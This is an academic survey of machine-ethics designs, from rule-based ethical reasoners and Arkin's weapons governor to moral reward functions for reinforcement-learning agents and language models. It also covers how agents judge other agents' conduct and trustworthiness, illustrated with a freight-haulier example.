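Cointe and colleagues adapt a case that Benjamin Constant put to Immanuel Kant. A fugitive is hiding in a host's house. A pursuer who means to kill the fugitive asks the host where he is, and threatens to kill the host too if the host doesn't help. The host can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. The host's two moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie.

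A duty-based principle tells the host to avoid any act that a moral rule forbids. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, permits an act with a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

- The act is good or neutral in itself.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately serious reason to allow the bad effect.

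None of Cointe and colleagues' principles is based on consequences, but an agent could be given a further principle that minimises expected deaths. With invented odds, telling the truth leads to one death. Lying works nine times in ten and otherwise gets both the host and the fugitive killed, so the expected number of deaths is 0.2. If the host refuses to answer, the pursuer kills him half the time but never finds the fugitive, so the expected number is 0.5.

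| | Breaks no moral rule | Expected deaths | Passes double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | No | 1.0 | Yes |
| Lie | No | 0.2 | No |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | 0.5 | Yes |

The host should refuse under the duty-based principle and lie under the consequence-based one. The doctrine of double effect rules out the lie because lying is bad in itself, but permits the other two acts. Cointe and colleagues rank double effect first and duty second, so their host refuses.

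The "yes" and "no" entries come from Cointe and colleagues, and some are open to dispute. Refusing avoids breaking a rule only if "prevent murders" doesn't cover the host's own murder. If it does, all three acts break a rule, and the host they model cannot choose between telling the truth and refusing. It is also unclear whether saving the host is a serious enough reason to give up the fugitive. The framework leaves such questions to whoever writes the function that returns yes or no.

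Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia wrote logic programs, published in 2015 and 2017, that represent events and their effects over time, work out what caused what, and only then apply a theory of what is good and a principle of what is right. A designer can replace one part without rewriting the others. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), which Felix Lindner, Martin Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel presented in 2017, describes a situation as a network of yes-or-no variables for acts and consequences, along with the value of each consequence and what the agent intends. Each ethical principle is a logical formula that the program checks against this description.

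To apply the doctrine of double effect, an agent must know how its act causes each outcome. Suppose a lorry with failed brakes is about to hit five people. The agent can steer it onto a side road, where it will kill one person, or order a van into its path, which will stop the lorry but kill the van's driver. A duty never to kill forbids both acts, while minimising deaths favours either over doing nothing. Double effect permits steering the lorry, because the five would survive even if nobody were on the side road. It is usually taken to forbid ordering the van into the lorry's path, because the driver's death seems to be part of what stops the lorry.

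But that last judgement depends on how the programmer draws the network. If the network treats the collision and the driver's death as one event, the death is a means and the program forbids the act. If it treats them as two events, the collision alone saves the five, the death is a side effect, and the program may permit the act. Philosophers have argued over this point for decades. A formal model doesn't remove the problem, but it does force the programmer to take a position that others can inspect.

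### A veto before firing

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is a narrower design for armed military robots. It sits between the controller, which proposes an act, and the weapons. Before the robot can fire, the governor goes through four checks:

1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No prohibition may apply. One example forbids attacks on targets near a cultural landmark.
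3. At least one obligation in the mission's orders must require force. The absence of a prohibition is not enough.
4. The governor searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. If the damage is still too high for the target's military importance, the robot does not fire.

When the governor blocks an attack, the robot continues its mission and its planner receives the reason. The prohibitions come from the laws of war, so it is clearer who chooses the rules here than it is for Robin Hood. The first check is the weak point because it depends on telling combatants from civilians. Arkin and two colleagues assumed that robots would eventually do this accurately enough, but a governor that receives the wrong label will apply the rules for combatants to a civilian, or the reverse.

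Arkin told the science writer Hyman that researchers who hand in such a project get little or no feedback, and that he could not say whether the US Defense Department would use the design.

A veto is useful where inaction is a tolerable default. Not firing a weapon is usually tolerable, but a car whose driver has failed to see a pedestrian needs to intervene.

### Learning a principle from ethicists

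In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) deal with that kind of case by having a program learn a principle from examples. In their driving example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. They score each option on five duties, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative ones for violating it. The table gives the better option's score on each duty minus the worse option's.

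| Case | Better option | Avoid collision | Stay in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver avoids an object by moving to a clear lane | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to hospital with a passenger | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
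| 5. Driver goes far over the limit for no clear reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver has not braked for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

A principle is a set of clauses, each with a minimum difference for every duty. One act is preferable to another if at least one clause holds in full:

$$p(a_1,a_2)=\bigvee_j\bigwedge_i\bigl(\Delta d_i\ge v_{i,j}\bigr)$$

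Here Δd_i is the difference between the two acts on duty i, and v_{i,j} is the minimum that clause j sets for it. The program starts with minimums so low that every act counts as preferable to every other. It also generates the reverse of each example, in which the worse act comes first, and raises the minimums until no reversed example passes. If a genuine example no longer passes either, it adds another clause. After the first four cases, one act is preferable to another if any of these holds:

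- The difference on staying in lane is at least 1.
- The difference on staying in lane is at least −1, on autonomy at least −1, and on preventing harm at least −3.
- The difference on avoiding collisions is at least 1.

This principle gives the wrong answer in both of the remaining cases. In case 6, leaving the driver in control scores the same as taking over on staying in lane, 2 points higher on autonomy and 2 points lower on preventing harm. The second clause therefore holds, and the car leaves the driver to hit the pedestrian. None of the clauses favours taking over. The error arises partly because the example scores the two options equally on avoiding a collision, although leaving the driver in control ends in hitting the pedestrian.

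Anderson and Anderson call verdicts on untested cases provisional, and the program can learn from cases 5 and 6 once somebody enters them. That is a reasonable reply while ethicists are still working on the principle, but a car on the road cannot detect which cases nobody thought of. The earlier medical system of Anderson, Anderson and Armen had an easier task because its dilemma allowed only 18 combinations of three duties, and four training cases produced a principle that covered the rest.

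Ethicists later agreed with GenEth's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or 88%. Agreement is the right test for this method, because Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. But a car that hands every disputed case back to the driver has still decided who is in control. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a decision not to act also has a moral side, and that keeping a machine out of use gives up its benefits.

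Explicit rules can also guide agents that learn by trial and error. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated smart grid in which rule-based agents judge learning agents that share energy. The learning agents adapted their behaviour when the judges' rules changed.

### Values that belong to different people

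A single principle is harder to justify when an agent's acts affect people with different values. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, argue that designers should specify ethics for the whole system as well as for each agent. They define the system as the people and organisations involved, the agents that act for them, and the norms between them. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, had proposed that these norms should give agents a basis for their decisions.

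Murukannaiah and colleagues distinguish between an individual "ethical posture", which governs how an agent responds to the values of those its actions affect, and a systemic one, which governs how the designers balance everyone's values. Suppose one timetable for a shared depot gives three hauliers satisfaction scores of 9, 9 and 3, and another gives them 6, 6 and 6. A designer with a utilitarian posture would choose the first because its total is higher, at 21 against 18, while one with an egalitarian posture would choose the second because it satisfies all three equally.

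The agents would also have to learn what people value. Murukannaiah and colleagues reject surveys, citing evidence that answers to hypothetical moral questions do not predict what people do. Values also change with circumstances. In one example, Charlie, who is visually impaired, wants his agent to photograph his surroundings and share the pictures with friends when he travels alone, but he does not need this when a trusted friend is with him. The agent should therefore observe what people do and how they react to its actions.

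An agent that learned from B's conduct might learn to hide cargo. Murukannaiah and colleagues' proposal offers a partial safeguard because the agent also learns from the sanctions that other people impose on it, but people can't sanction an act they don't know about.

All this is a research agenda rather than a working system. Its six open questions are how to represent such a system, how its agents should decide, how to verify it, how to simulate it, how to learn people's values, and how to negotiate between them. *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems* (2022) still called for ways to apply ethical principles consistently to dilemmas with several users.

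### Settling conflicts by argument

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, give a full procedure for one part of this problem. Jiminy, which they name after Pinocchio's cricket, advises an agent when the norms of its stakeholders conflict. Their example is a smart speaker that has overheard signs of a grave danger to society. It has three stakeholders:

- The law requires the speaker's behaviour to be lawful. It also requires firms doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
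- The user wants devices that collect data to protect privacy, and devices that learn of a grave danger to report it.
- The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects such a danger. It also accepts that a company registered in Norway does business there.

In formal argumentation, an argument applies norms to facts and reaches a conclusion. One argument defeats another if their conclusions conflict and the first is not weaker than the second. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member defeats another and the set defeats every outside argument that defeats a member. Jiminy looks for the largest acceptable sets. If two of these sets contain conflicting obligations, there is a dilemma, and Jiminy moves to the next level.

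| Level | What Jiminy considers | Obligations that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder separately | Law: act lawfully. User: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission |
| 2 | All their arguments together | Either collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| 3 | Arguments that combine different stakeholders' norms | Act lawfully, report and comply with the GDPR; or collect data and report; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
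| 4 | Norms that rank the stakeholders | Act lawfully, report and comply with the GDPR |

The third level adds an argument that neither the law nor the manufacturer could make alone. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the manufacturer does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. This argument gives Jiminy three options instead of two. In a variant where the law permits the speaker not to protect privacy instead of requiring compliance with the GDPR, the third level settles the matter because permissions defeat obligations.

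At the fourth level, Jiminy applies its own norms, which rank the law above the manufacturer when a device collects data and above the user when there is a grave danger. The speaker therefore reports what it heard, overriding the user's privacy. If the second norm ranked the user above the law, the same procedure would recommend protecting privacy and drop the duty to report.

Liao and colleagues want to avoid letting any one stakeholder define what is moral, and they also reject majority voting. Yet in their main example a ranking of the stakeholders settles the dispute, and they take the ranking norms as given. Their system, Jiminy, does at least use the ranking only after the other methods have failed, and the ranking varies with the situation. When there is no danger, for example, the user ranks above the law. Jiminy can also show which norm defeated which argument, so users who disagree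 with a decision can see how it was reached.

Unforeseen situations are a problem here too, because the agent falls back on its ordinary program when the facts match none of the stakeholders' norms. Liao and colleagues reply that stakeholders can add norms later, as legislators amend laws when new threats appear. The comparison is fair, but a norm added after someone has been harmed does little for that person.

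The reasoning can also be slow, since the number of candidate sets grows exponentially as Jiminy adds arguments. For urgent decisions, such as those of self-driving cars, Liao and colleagues suggest working up through the levels and stopping at a deadline. They expect the advice to improve at each level, but in their own example, a speaker that stopped at the third level would face more options than one that stopped at the second. If a dilemma remains at the end, Jiminy can leave the agent free to choose, so the agent gets no guidance in the hardest cases.

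### Written rules and language models

All these programs need facts in a fixed vocabulary, such as "Paul is poor" or "the speaker has detected a danger". Language models can work from ordinary text, so designers have begun to combine them with explicit rules. In 2025, Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules for language-model agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking a person. A separate program enforces the rules while the agent runs and, like Arkin's governor, checks an act before the agent carries it out.

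OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024, instead trains a model on the text of safety policies and teaches it to reason about the relevant ones before it answers. This removes the need to translate every situation into fixed terms, but an observer can no longer prove that the model will apply a given rule.

The freight case shows what each design might miss. A's owner could write an enforced rule that stops any booking with undeclared hazardous cargo. If B enters "machine parts" on the form, the rule lets the load through. A language model that also reads B's messages to its driver might detect that the parts are drums of acid, but it might also accept an excuse that would not affect the fixed rule.

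## Training an agent to act morally with rewards

A designer who cannot foresee every situation may prefer to let an agent learn how to act instead of writing out its moral rules. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a numerical reward, so the designer has to express a moral theory as that reward.

### Moral theories as formulas

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for repeated two-player games. A selfish learner maximises its own payoff from the game, while a moral learner maximises a separate moral reward. If R_M is the learner's payoff in a round and R_O is its opponent's, the main moral rewards are:

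$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Utilitarian:}\quad & R_M+R_O\\
\text{Duty-based:}\quad & -\xi\ \text{for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise } 0\\
\text{Equality:}\quad & 1-\frac{|R_M-R_O|}{R_M+R_O}\\
\text{Kindness:}\quad & \xi\ \text{for cooperating, otherwise } 0
\end{aligned}$$

The equality and kindness rewards represent virtue ethics, which judges an agent by its character. Because a person can have several virtues, a fifth learner weights the two equally, with the kindness reward scaled to 1. Elsewhere ξ is 5, about the size of the largest payoff.

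In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 2 each. A lone defector gets 4 and its partner 1.

| Learner's reward | Both cooperate | Learner cooperates alone | Learner defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality and kindness | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

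Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating always scores higher, by 6 to 5 against a cooperator and by 5 to 4 against a defector. Under the equality reward, the best move is to match the opponent's. Mutual defection scores as high as mutual cooperation, although it leaves both players poorer. The mixed reward favours cooperation against either opponent, unless equality has more than 62.5% of the weight, in which case defecting against a defector scores higher.

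The duty-based reward is missing from the table because it depends on the opponent's previous move. The agent loses 5 for defecting if the opponent cooperated last time and nothing otherwise.

The learners do not know these scores in advance. Each keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the long-run reward of making move a in situation s. The situation consists of both players' last moves. After every round, the learner corrects one entry:

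$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here R is the reward the learner has just received and s′ is the new situation. α (0.01) sets the size of each correction, and γ (0.9) sets how much future rewards count. The learner moves at random at first and gradually shifts to the move with the highest value.

### How selfish learners exploit moral ones

Tennant and colleagues paired every type of learner with every other for 10,000 rounds and repeated each pairing 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian, duty-based, kind and mixed learners always learned to cooperate with each other. The selfish learner learned to defect against everyone, so it exploited all four in every run, earning 4 points a round while they earned 1.

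The result was less extreme in two games with different payoffs. In the volunteer's dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players (1 each), so even a selfish player would rather cooperate than have both defect. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives both players their highest payoff (5 each), so a selfish player defects only if it doubts that its partner will cooperate.

| Game | Runs in which the selfish learner exploited a cooperative moral learner | Runs in which both cooperated |
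|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 0% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 56–57% | Over 40% |
| Stag hunt | Up to 43% | Over 55% |

The utilitarian learner is working as designed when it lets itself be exploited. Its reward includes the exploiter's gain, so cooperating with a defector, which gives the pair a total of 5, is better than defecting too, which gives them 4. A designer who wants the agent to protect its owner has to include that goal in the reward.

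The duty-based learner has no such reason to keep cooperating with a defector, because either move then scores 0. The defector exploits it completely, but this may depend on how the program breaks ties, since the learner's table entries for the two moves stay tied at 0. The result is therefore weak evidence that a duty of this kind makes an agent defenceless.

Only the equality learner defended itself against the selfish learner, defecting in every run. But two equality learners ended in mutual defection half the time, and an equality learner exploited the cooperative types in 15–20% of runs. Longer training slowly made the equality learner cooperative, so the exploitation came from unfinished learning.

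*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested whether agents that can choose their partners avoid exploiters. Each population of 16 had eight learners of one type and one learner of each of eight other types, including malicious types such as one that received a reward of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. The learners saw everyone's last move before choosing a partner.

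About 70% of players cooperated when utilitarian or kind learners were in the majority, compared with about 60% when duty-based learners were. The duty-based learners cooperated almost all the time, but they mostly chose aggressive partners, which defected against them. This choice fit their reward, because an agent that only meets defectors can never break a rule against betraying cooperators. Duty-based learners earned the lowest game payoffs of any type, and their choice of partners gave the aggressive learners especially high payoffs.

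Selfish learners mostly defected in these populations too. They cooperated most, nearly 40% of the time, when equality learners were in the majority. The equality learners themselves cooperated only about 40% of the time in those populations.

### Moral rewards for language models

Language models don't reliably put morality before payoffs without special training. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), for example, GPT-4o-mini scored only 33% for moral behaviour in games without a moral framing. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used their rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model with about two billion parameters.

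The model read a payoff table and the two players' last moves, then answered "action1" or "action2". The prompt avoided the words "prisoner's dilemma", "cooperate" and "defect", so that the model could not simply repeat what it had read about the game. Its main opponent played tit for tat, which means copying the other player's last move. After each batch of games, the training algorithm adjusted the model to make well-rewarded answers more likely. Over 1,000 batches, the model learned the following:

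- With the game's own payoffs as the reward, it learned to defect.
- With the duty-based reward, it stopped defecting against cooperators almost entirely.
- With the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate.
- With the payoffs plus the duty-based penalty, it cooperated about half the time but avoided defecting against cooperators.

The first model is a poor example of successful selfishness because it learned to take the larger immediate payoff. Against tit for tat, constant defection soon earns 1 point a round in this version of the game, while constant cooperation earns 3.

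Moral training could also reverse learned selfish behavior. After 500 batches of training on the game's payoffs and then 500 on a moral reward, the model defected less, and in later tests it played much like the models trained only on moral rewards.

Tennant and colleagues then tried the trained models on four other games, with the actions renamed. The duty-based model almost never defected against a cooperator in any of them. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly always, even in a game where defecting would have produced the higher total. Cooperating had maximised the total in training, so the model had learned to cooperate rather than to work out the total for each new game.

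The models also could not adjust when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", which supports this reading. They tended to repeat their trained pattern even when prompts had no payoffs. These findings come from a very small model, and a larger one might learn the principle itself. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a simpler method with GPT-4o. It computes the best choices under a selfish and a moral utility function and trains the model to imitate them.

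### Rewards for helping the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin, the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) built maximin into agents called RAWL·E. They wanted a principle from outside the agents' society because agents that learn only from what others do can pick up unfair customs.

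After each act, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after, and adds a sanction F to its ordinary reward:

$$F=\begin{cases}+\xi & \text{if the lowest well-being rose}\\ 0 & \text{if it stayed the same}\\ -\xi & \text{if it fell}\end{cases}$$

In the tests, ξ was 0.4, and an agent also lost 0.4 if it passed up an act that would have helped the worst-off. Four agents gathered berries on a grid and could eat them or throw them to each other. In one version, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries than others.

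The sanction reverses the immediate incentive to eat a berry rather than throw it. An ordinary agent got a reward of 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. A RAWL·E agent got 0.8 for eating, or 0.4 after the sanction if it could have helped the worst-off instead. It got 0.9 (0.5 plus 0.4) for throwing the berry to the worst-off.

| Allotment test, average result | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
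|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being, in days left to live | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of the simulation, out of 50 steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The gain in the lowest well-being was large, but the difference in berries eaten was not statistically significant, and the societies survived only slightly longer. RAWL·E agents also developed stronger norms of sharing, where a norm is a behaviour at least 90% of the agents adopted. For example, an agent in good health with some berries would throw one when a neighbour was doing badly.

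Woodgate and colleagues did not test ordinary agents with a larger fixed reward for throwing berries, so some of the improvement may have come from rewarding agents more for sharing, regardless of who received the berry.

The formula also ignores the size of a change. If three agents' well-being goes from 9, 9 and 3 to 4, 4 and 3.1, the agent responsible earns the full bonus, even though total well-being has nearly halved. Philosophers have long made this objection to maximin. A designer could reduce the problem by also rewarding the total.

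### Sharing energy when values change

People may change their minds about what is fair after an agent has learned. Many learning methods gradually reduce the size of their corrections, which helps the agent settle on a behaviour but makes it slow to respond to a new reward. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) proposes two algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, that keep learning at a constant rate.

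They tested the algorithms on a simulated neighbourhood of households, offices and schools that share power from a small hydroelectric plant. Each building can also store energy and trade with the national grid. Energy amounts are continuous, so a plain Q-table cannot handle them. Dividing just two quantities into 1,001 levels each would give over a million possible actions, and each agent sets six quantities after observing eleven.

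QSOM replaces the continuous amounts with a limited number of typical cases. It uses two self-organising maps, networks in which each node stores a typical example and moves towards the data it receives. An agent takes the following steps:

1. It finds the node in its state map that is closest to what it observes. That node identifies a row of the Q-table.
2. It picks a column at random, with higher chances for actions with higher values.
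3. It looks up the column's node in its action map, which gives the six amounts, and changes them slightly to explore.
4. If the changed action turns out better than the Q-table predicted, it moves the action map towards that action. It then updates the Q-table and the state map.

QDSOM works the same way but uses dynamic maps, which can reorganise themselves after a sudden change.

The rewards measure each building's contribution by comparing the neighbourhood with and without it. For fairness, Chaput and colleagues use the Hoover index H, the share of all comfort that would have to change hands to make everybody equal. The reward for agent i is

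$$R_i=\bigl(1-H(\text{all})\bigr)-\bigl(1-H(\text{all except } i)\bigr)$$

Suppose three buildings have comfort levels of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The index is 0.22 with all three, 0 without the deprived building and 0.3 without one of the comfortable ones. The deprived building therefore gets a reward of −0.22 and the comfortable ones get 0.08 each. All three can raise their reward by narrowing the gap, but only the deprived building is penalised, even though there may have been no energy left for it to take.

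Another reward gives a weight of 0.8 to avoiding over-consumption and 0.2 to the building's own comfort. A third multiplies the two scores, so that a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on the other. If an agent scores 0.1 on avoiding over-consumption and 0.9 on comfort, the weighted sum is 0.26 and the product is 0.09. Chaput and colleagues also changed the reward partway through some simulations. They report that both algorithms adapted and outperformed standard reinforcement-learning methods.

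### Making the ethical policy the best one

Chaput and colleagues call their way of combining goals naive, and nothing in it shows that 0.8 is enough weight for the ethical part. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate how much is enough. As *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains, they keep the agent's own goal R₀ separate from an ethical reward. The ethical reward has a normative part, R_N, for following norms, and an evaluative part, R_E, for doing praiseworthy things. They then combine them as

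$$R=R_0+w\,(R_N+R_E)$$

Their algorithm finds the smallest weight w for which every optimal policy under R also earns the maximum ethical reward. They call the result an ethical environment, because an agent that maximises its reward there will learn to behave ethically.

Suppose agent A can earn 50 by hiding hazardous cargo or 20 by declaring it, and hiding it also has an ethical reward of −10, multiplied by a weight w. Declaring is better if 20 > 50 − 10w, so A declares the cargo when w is above 3.

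This guarantee is stronger than any the other designs offer, but it holds only for the payoffs in the model. At w = 4, A would hide the cargo for any customer who paid more than 60, and preventing this when a customer offered 500 would require a weight above 48. The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which an agent may not have found when training stops.

### When does trained behaviour count as moral?

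A reward can make an agent behave well without giving anyone grounds to call its behaviour moral. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask when the word applies. Their argument has three steps:

1. Morality and self-interest are separate standards. An act can be good for the agent and morally wrong.
2. In reinforcement learning, a reward function and the aim of maximising it supply a standard. The ordinary reward supplies the standard of self-interest.
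3. A moral standard therefore needs its own reward function. Behaviour counts as moral if it follows a policy that maximises the moral reward.

Knoks and Slavkovik consider a 2019 system by Noothigattu and colleagues, in which Pac-Man learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The learned rewards mixed avoiding ghosts with scoring points. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the behaviour moral or immoral, because no separate moral function exists.

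This seems too strict. An observer could write down a penalty of 1 for each ghost eaten and judge Pac-Man by it afterwards, however the agent was trained. We judge people this way without knowing what shaped them. The argument does support the weaker demand that designers state the moral standard separately from the task, so that others can check behaviour against it. RAWL·E meets this demand because its sanction is a separate formula. But the agent maximises the sum of the sanction and its ordinary reward, so its best policy may differ from the best policy under the sanction alone.

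The criterion can also be too permissive. The malicious learner in Tennant and colleagues' population has its own reward function, and if a designer labelled that function "moral", betraying cooperators would count as right. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a similar case, Abel and colleagues' "Cake or Death", in which an agent is unsure whether it ought to bake people a cake or kill them. It learns to ask first and then do whatever the answer favours, so in one of the two possible cases killing three people is morally right. Knoks and Slavkovik call this moral theory very odd, but their criterion cannot rule it out because it tests only whether there is a standard to judge by. Deciding whether the standard is a good one still requires ethics.

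The duty-based learners that chose aggressive partners are harder to judge because their rule was sensible. They avoided the penalty, so they behaved morally by this criterion, but they also enriched the worst agents in the population. The problem was relying on a single rule, and a second reward for avoiding aggressors might have corrected it.

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer designs with several moral rewards, since moral reasons differ in kind and cannot always be added together. A 2026 version of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' work uses such a design, in which the agent maximises its most important value first, then the next, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the order of the values never changes, although a promise might outweigh another person's welfare in one situation and not in another. They also object that the system treats the agent's own achievement as an ethical value and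 lets it rank above some of the others, so the agent may sometimes put success before morality.

Even with several rewards, an agent can justify an act only by saying that it maximised them. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and Jahn (2024) propose an agent that learns moral reasons from the feedback of a "moral judge" and uses them to restrict what its reward-trained part may do. If A worked this way and the judge had taught it that hidden cargo matters, it could refuse a load from B and cite the hidden cargo as its reason.

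## Judging other agents' morals and choosing partners by the result

An agent can apply its moral rules and ethical principles to other agents' acts as well as its own. B hid hazardous cargo on seven of ten trips, and A can score that conduct separately from B's punctuality. *Trust and Cooperation* builds on an earlier model in which an agent seems trustworthy because of its ability, benevolence and integrity. B's delivery times are evidence of its ability, and its handling of cargo is evidence of its integrity.

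In the 2018 report of the French research project ETHICAA, Boissier and colleagues describe how an agent could compute a score for conduct and how agents with different values could form coalitions.

### Whose beliefs and whose rules

To judge another agent, the judge runs its own ethical judgment process and checks whether the other's act is among those that come out as right. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of judgement by how much the judge borrows from the agent it is judging:

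- In a blind judgement, the judge knows only the act. It uses its own beliefs, desires, moral rules and ethical principles.
- In a partly informed judgement, it replaces some of these with the other agent's. It may borrow the other's view of the situation, its moral rules and values, or its ethical principles.
- In a fully informed judgement, it replaces them all.

In their test program, Little John gives money to Peter. Robin Hood believes that Paul is the only poor agent, so he counts giving to Paul as the only right act, and his blind verdict on Little John is "unethical". Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin Hood repeats the judgement using Little John's beliefs, the verdict is "ethical", although the act and Robin Hood's moral rules have not changed.

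The blind test is also very strict because Robin Hood approves only of what he would have done himself. He would have condemned Little John even for standing still.

The freight case shows what each kind of judgement excuses. Suppose B and C each carry undeclared drums of acid. B knew about the acid and has no moral rule against hiding it. C has such a rule but believed a false form that listed machine parts. A also has the rule, and its only ethical principle is to reject acts that a moral rule forbids.

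| What A borrows from the haulier | Verdict on C | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind) | Wrong | Wrong |
| Its beliefs and desires | Right | Wrong |
| Its moral rules and values | Wrong | Right |
| Everything (fully informed) | Right | Right |

Using only the haulier's beliefs and desires gives the fairest result here, because it excuses an honest mistake without excusing B. A fully informed judgement tests only whether an agent follows its own ethics, which doesn't help when those ethics are the problem, as they are with B. Using the judged agent's moral rules makes more sense when the rules come with a role, and Cointe and colleagues mention judging a doctor by the medical code.

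But A cannot look up what C believed. Cointe and colleagues do not specify how agents learn each other's beliefs and rules, and B has good reason to claim that it believed the form too. Watching what agents do helps only partly. In an example from Boissier and colleagues, Little John thinks it immoral to steal from the poor, while Friar Tuck thinks it immoral to steal from anyone. If Little John checks only whether Tuck steals from the poor, he will never learn that Tuck's rule is broader.

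### The ethical image

A single verdict is weak evidence about a partner, so Boissier and colleagues combine verdicts into an ethical image. Let EC be the set of another agent's acts that A has judged over some period, EC⁺ the acts among them that A's ethics approves, and w_k the weight of act k. Then

$$\text{ethical image}=\frac{\sum_{k\in EC^{+}}w_k}{\sum_{k\in EC}w_k}$$

The weight can depend on how recent the act was or how serious its consequences were. In the project's test program, an image below 0.4 is "improper", one from 0.4 up to 0.6 is "neutral", and anything higher is "congruent". Boissier and colleagues call these cut-offs arbitrary.

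Suppose A approves of every trip on which B hid nothing. The label then depends heavily on the weights:

| How A weighs B's ten trips | Calculation | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 3/10 | 0.30 | Improper |
| Hidden cargo counts double because of the danger | 3/17 | 0.18 | Improper |
| The three good trips are the latest and count triple | 9/16 | 0.56 | Neutral |
| The three good trips are the latest and count fourfold | 12/19 | 0.63 | Congruent |

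A has one ethical image of B but can have several moral images, each based on a different set of moral rules. It might keep one for honesty and another for care of the environment. A moral image depends on a threshold, which sets how good an act must be to count. Suppose B carried a declared hazardous load on one of its three good trips, which is moral under A's rules, and carried flour on the other two, which is neither moral nor immoral. B's moral image is 0.3 if neutral acts count and 0.1 if only moral acts do.

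Unlike the beta formula, the image does not adjust for short records. A single approved act gives an image of 1, a single condemned act gives 0, and D has no image.

### Tolerance, forgiveness and the effect of trust

For Boissier and colleagues, the way an agent builds trust can itself be moral or immoral. A tolerant agent uses a low moral threshold until it has seen enough acts to judge by. In the example above, A would let the flour trips count in B's favour at first and require positively moral acts later. A forgiving agent gives recent acts more weight. An agent could even have a rule that building trust without tolerance and forgiveness is immoral. Boissier and colleagues connect this idea with a 1960 article by H. Horsburgh on the ethics of trust.

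Forgiveness helps agents that cheat, as forgetting does in the beta formula. If recent trips count at least 3.5 times as much as older ones, B needs only three clean trips after seven dangerous ones to be judged "congruent".

Bonnet (2023), in *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*, contrasts forgiving trust, which rests only on recent judgements, with intransigent trust, which is given only to agents whose behaviour the judge finds ethical. Bonnet gives an example of a rule for choosing between them: it is moral to be intransigent with agents on which human lives depend. A could therefore forgive B when the load is flour and refuse B when the load is acid. This seems better than using one policy for every job, since misplaced trust could do much more harm with acid than with flour.

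Trust then affects A's own moral reasoning. Boissier and colleagues suggest that delegating only to ethically trusted agents could support the value of responsibility. In the freight case this would work as follows:

1. A judges B's ten trips with equal weights and gets an image of 0.3.
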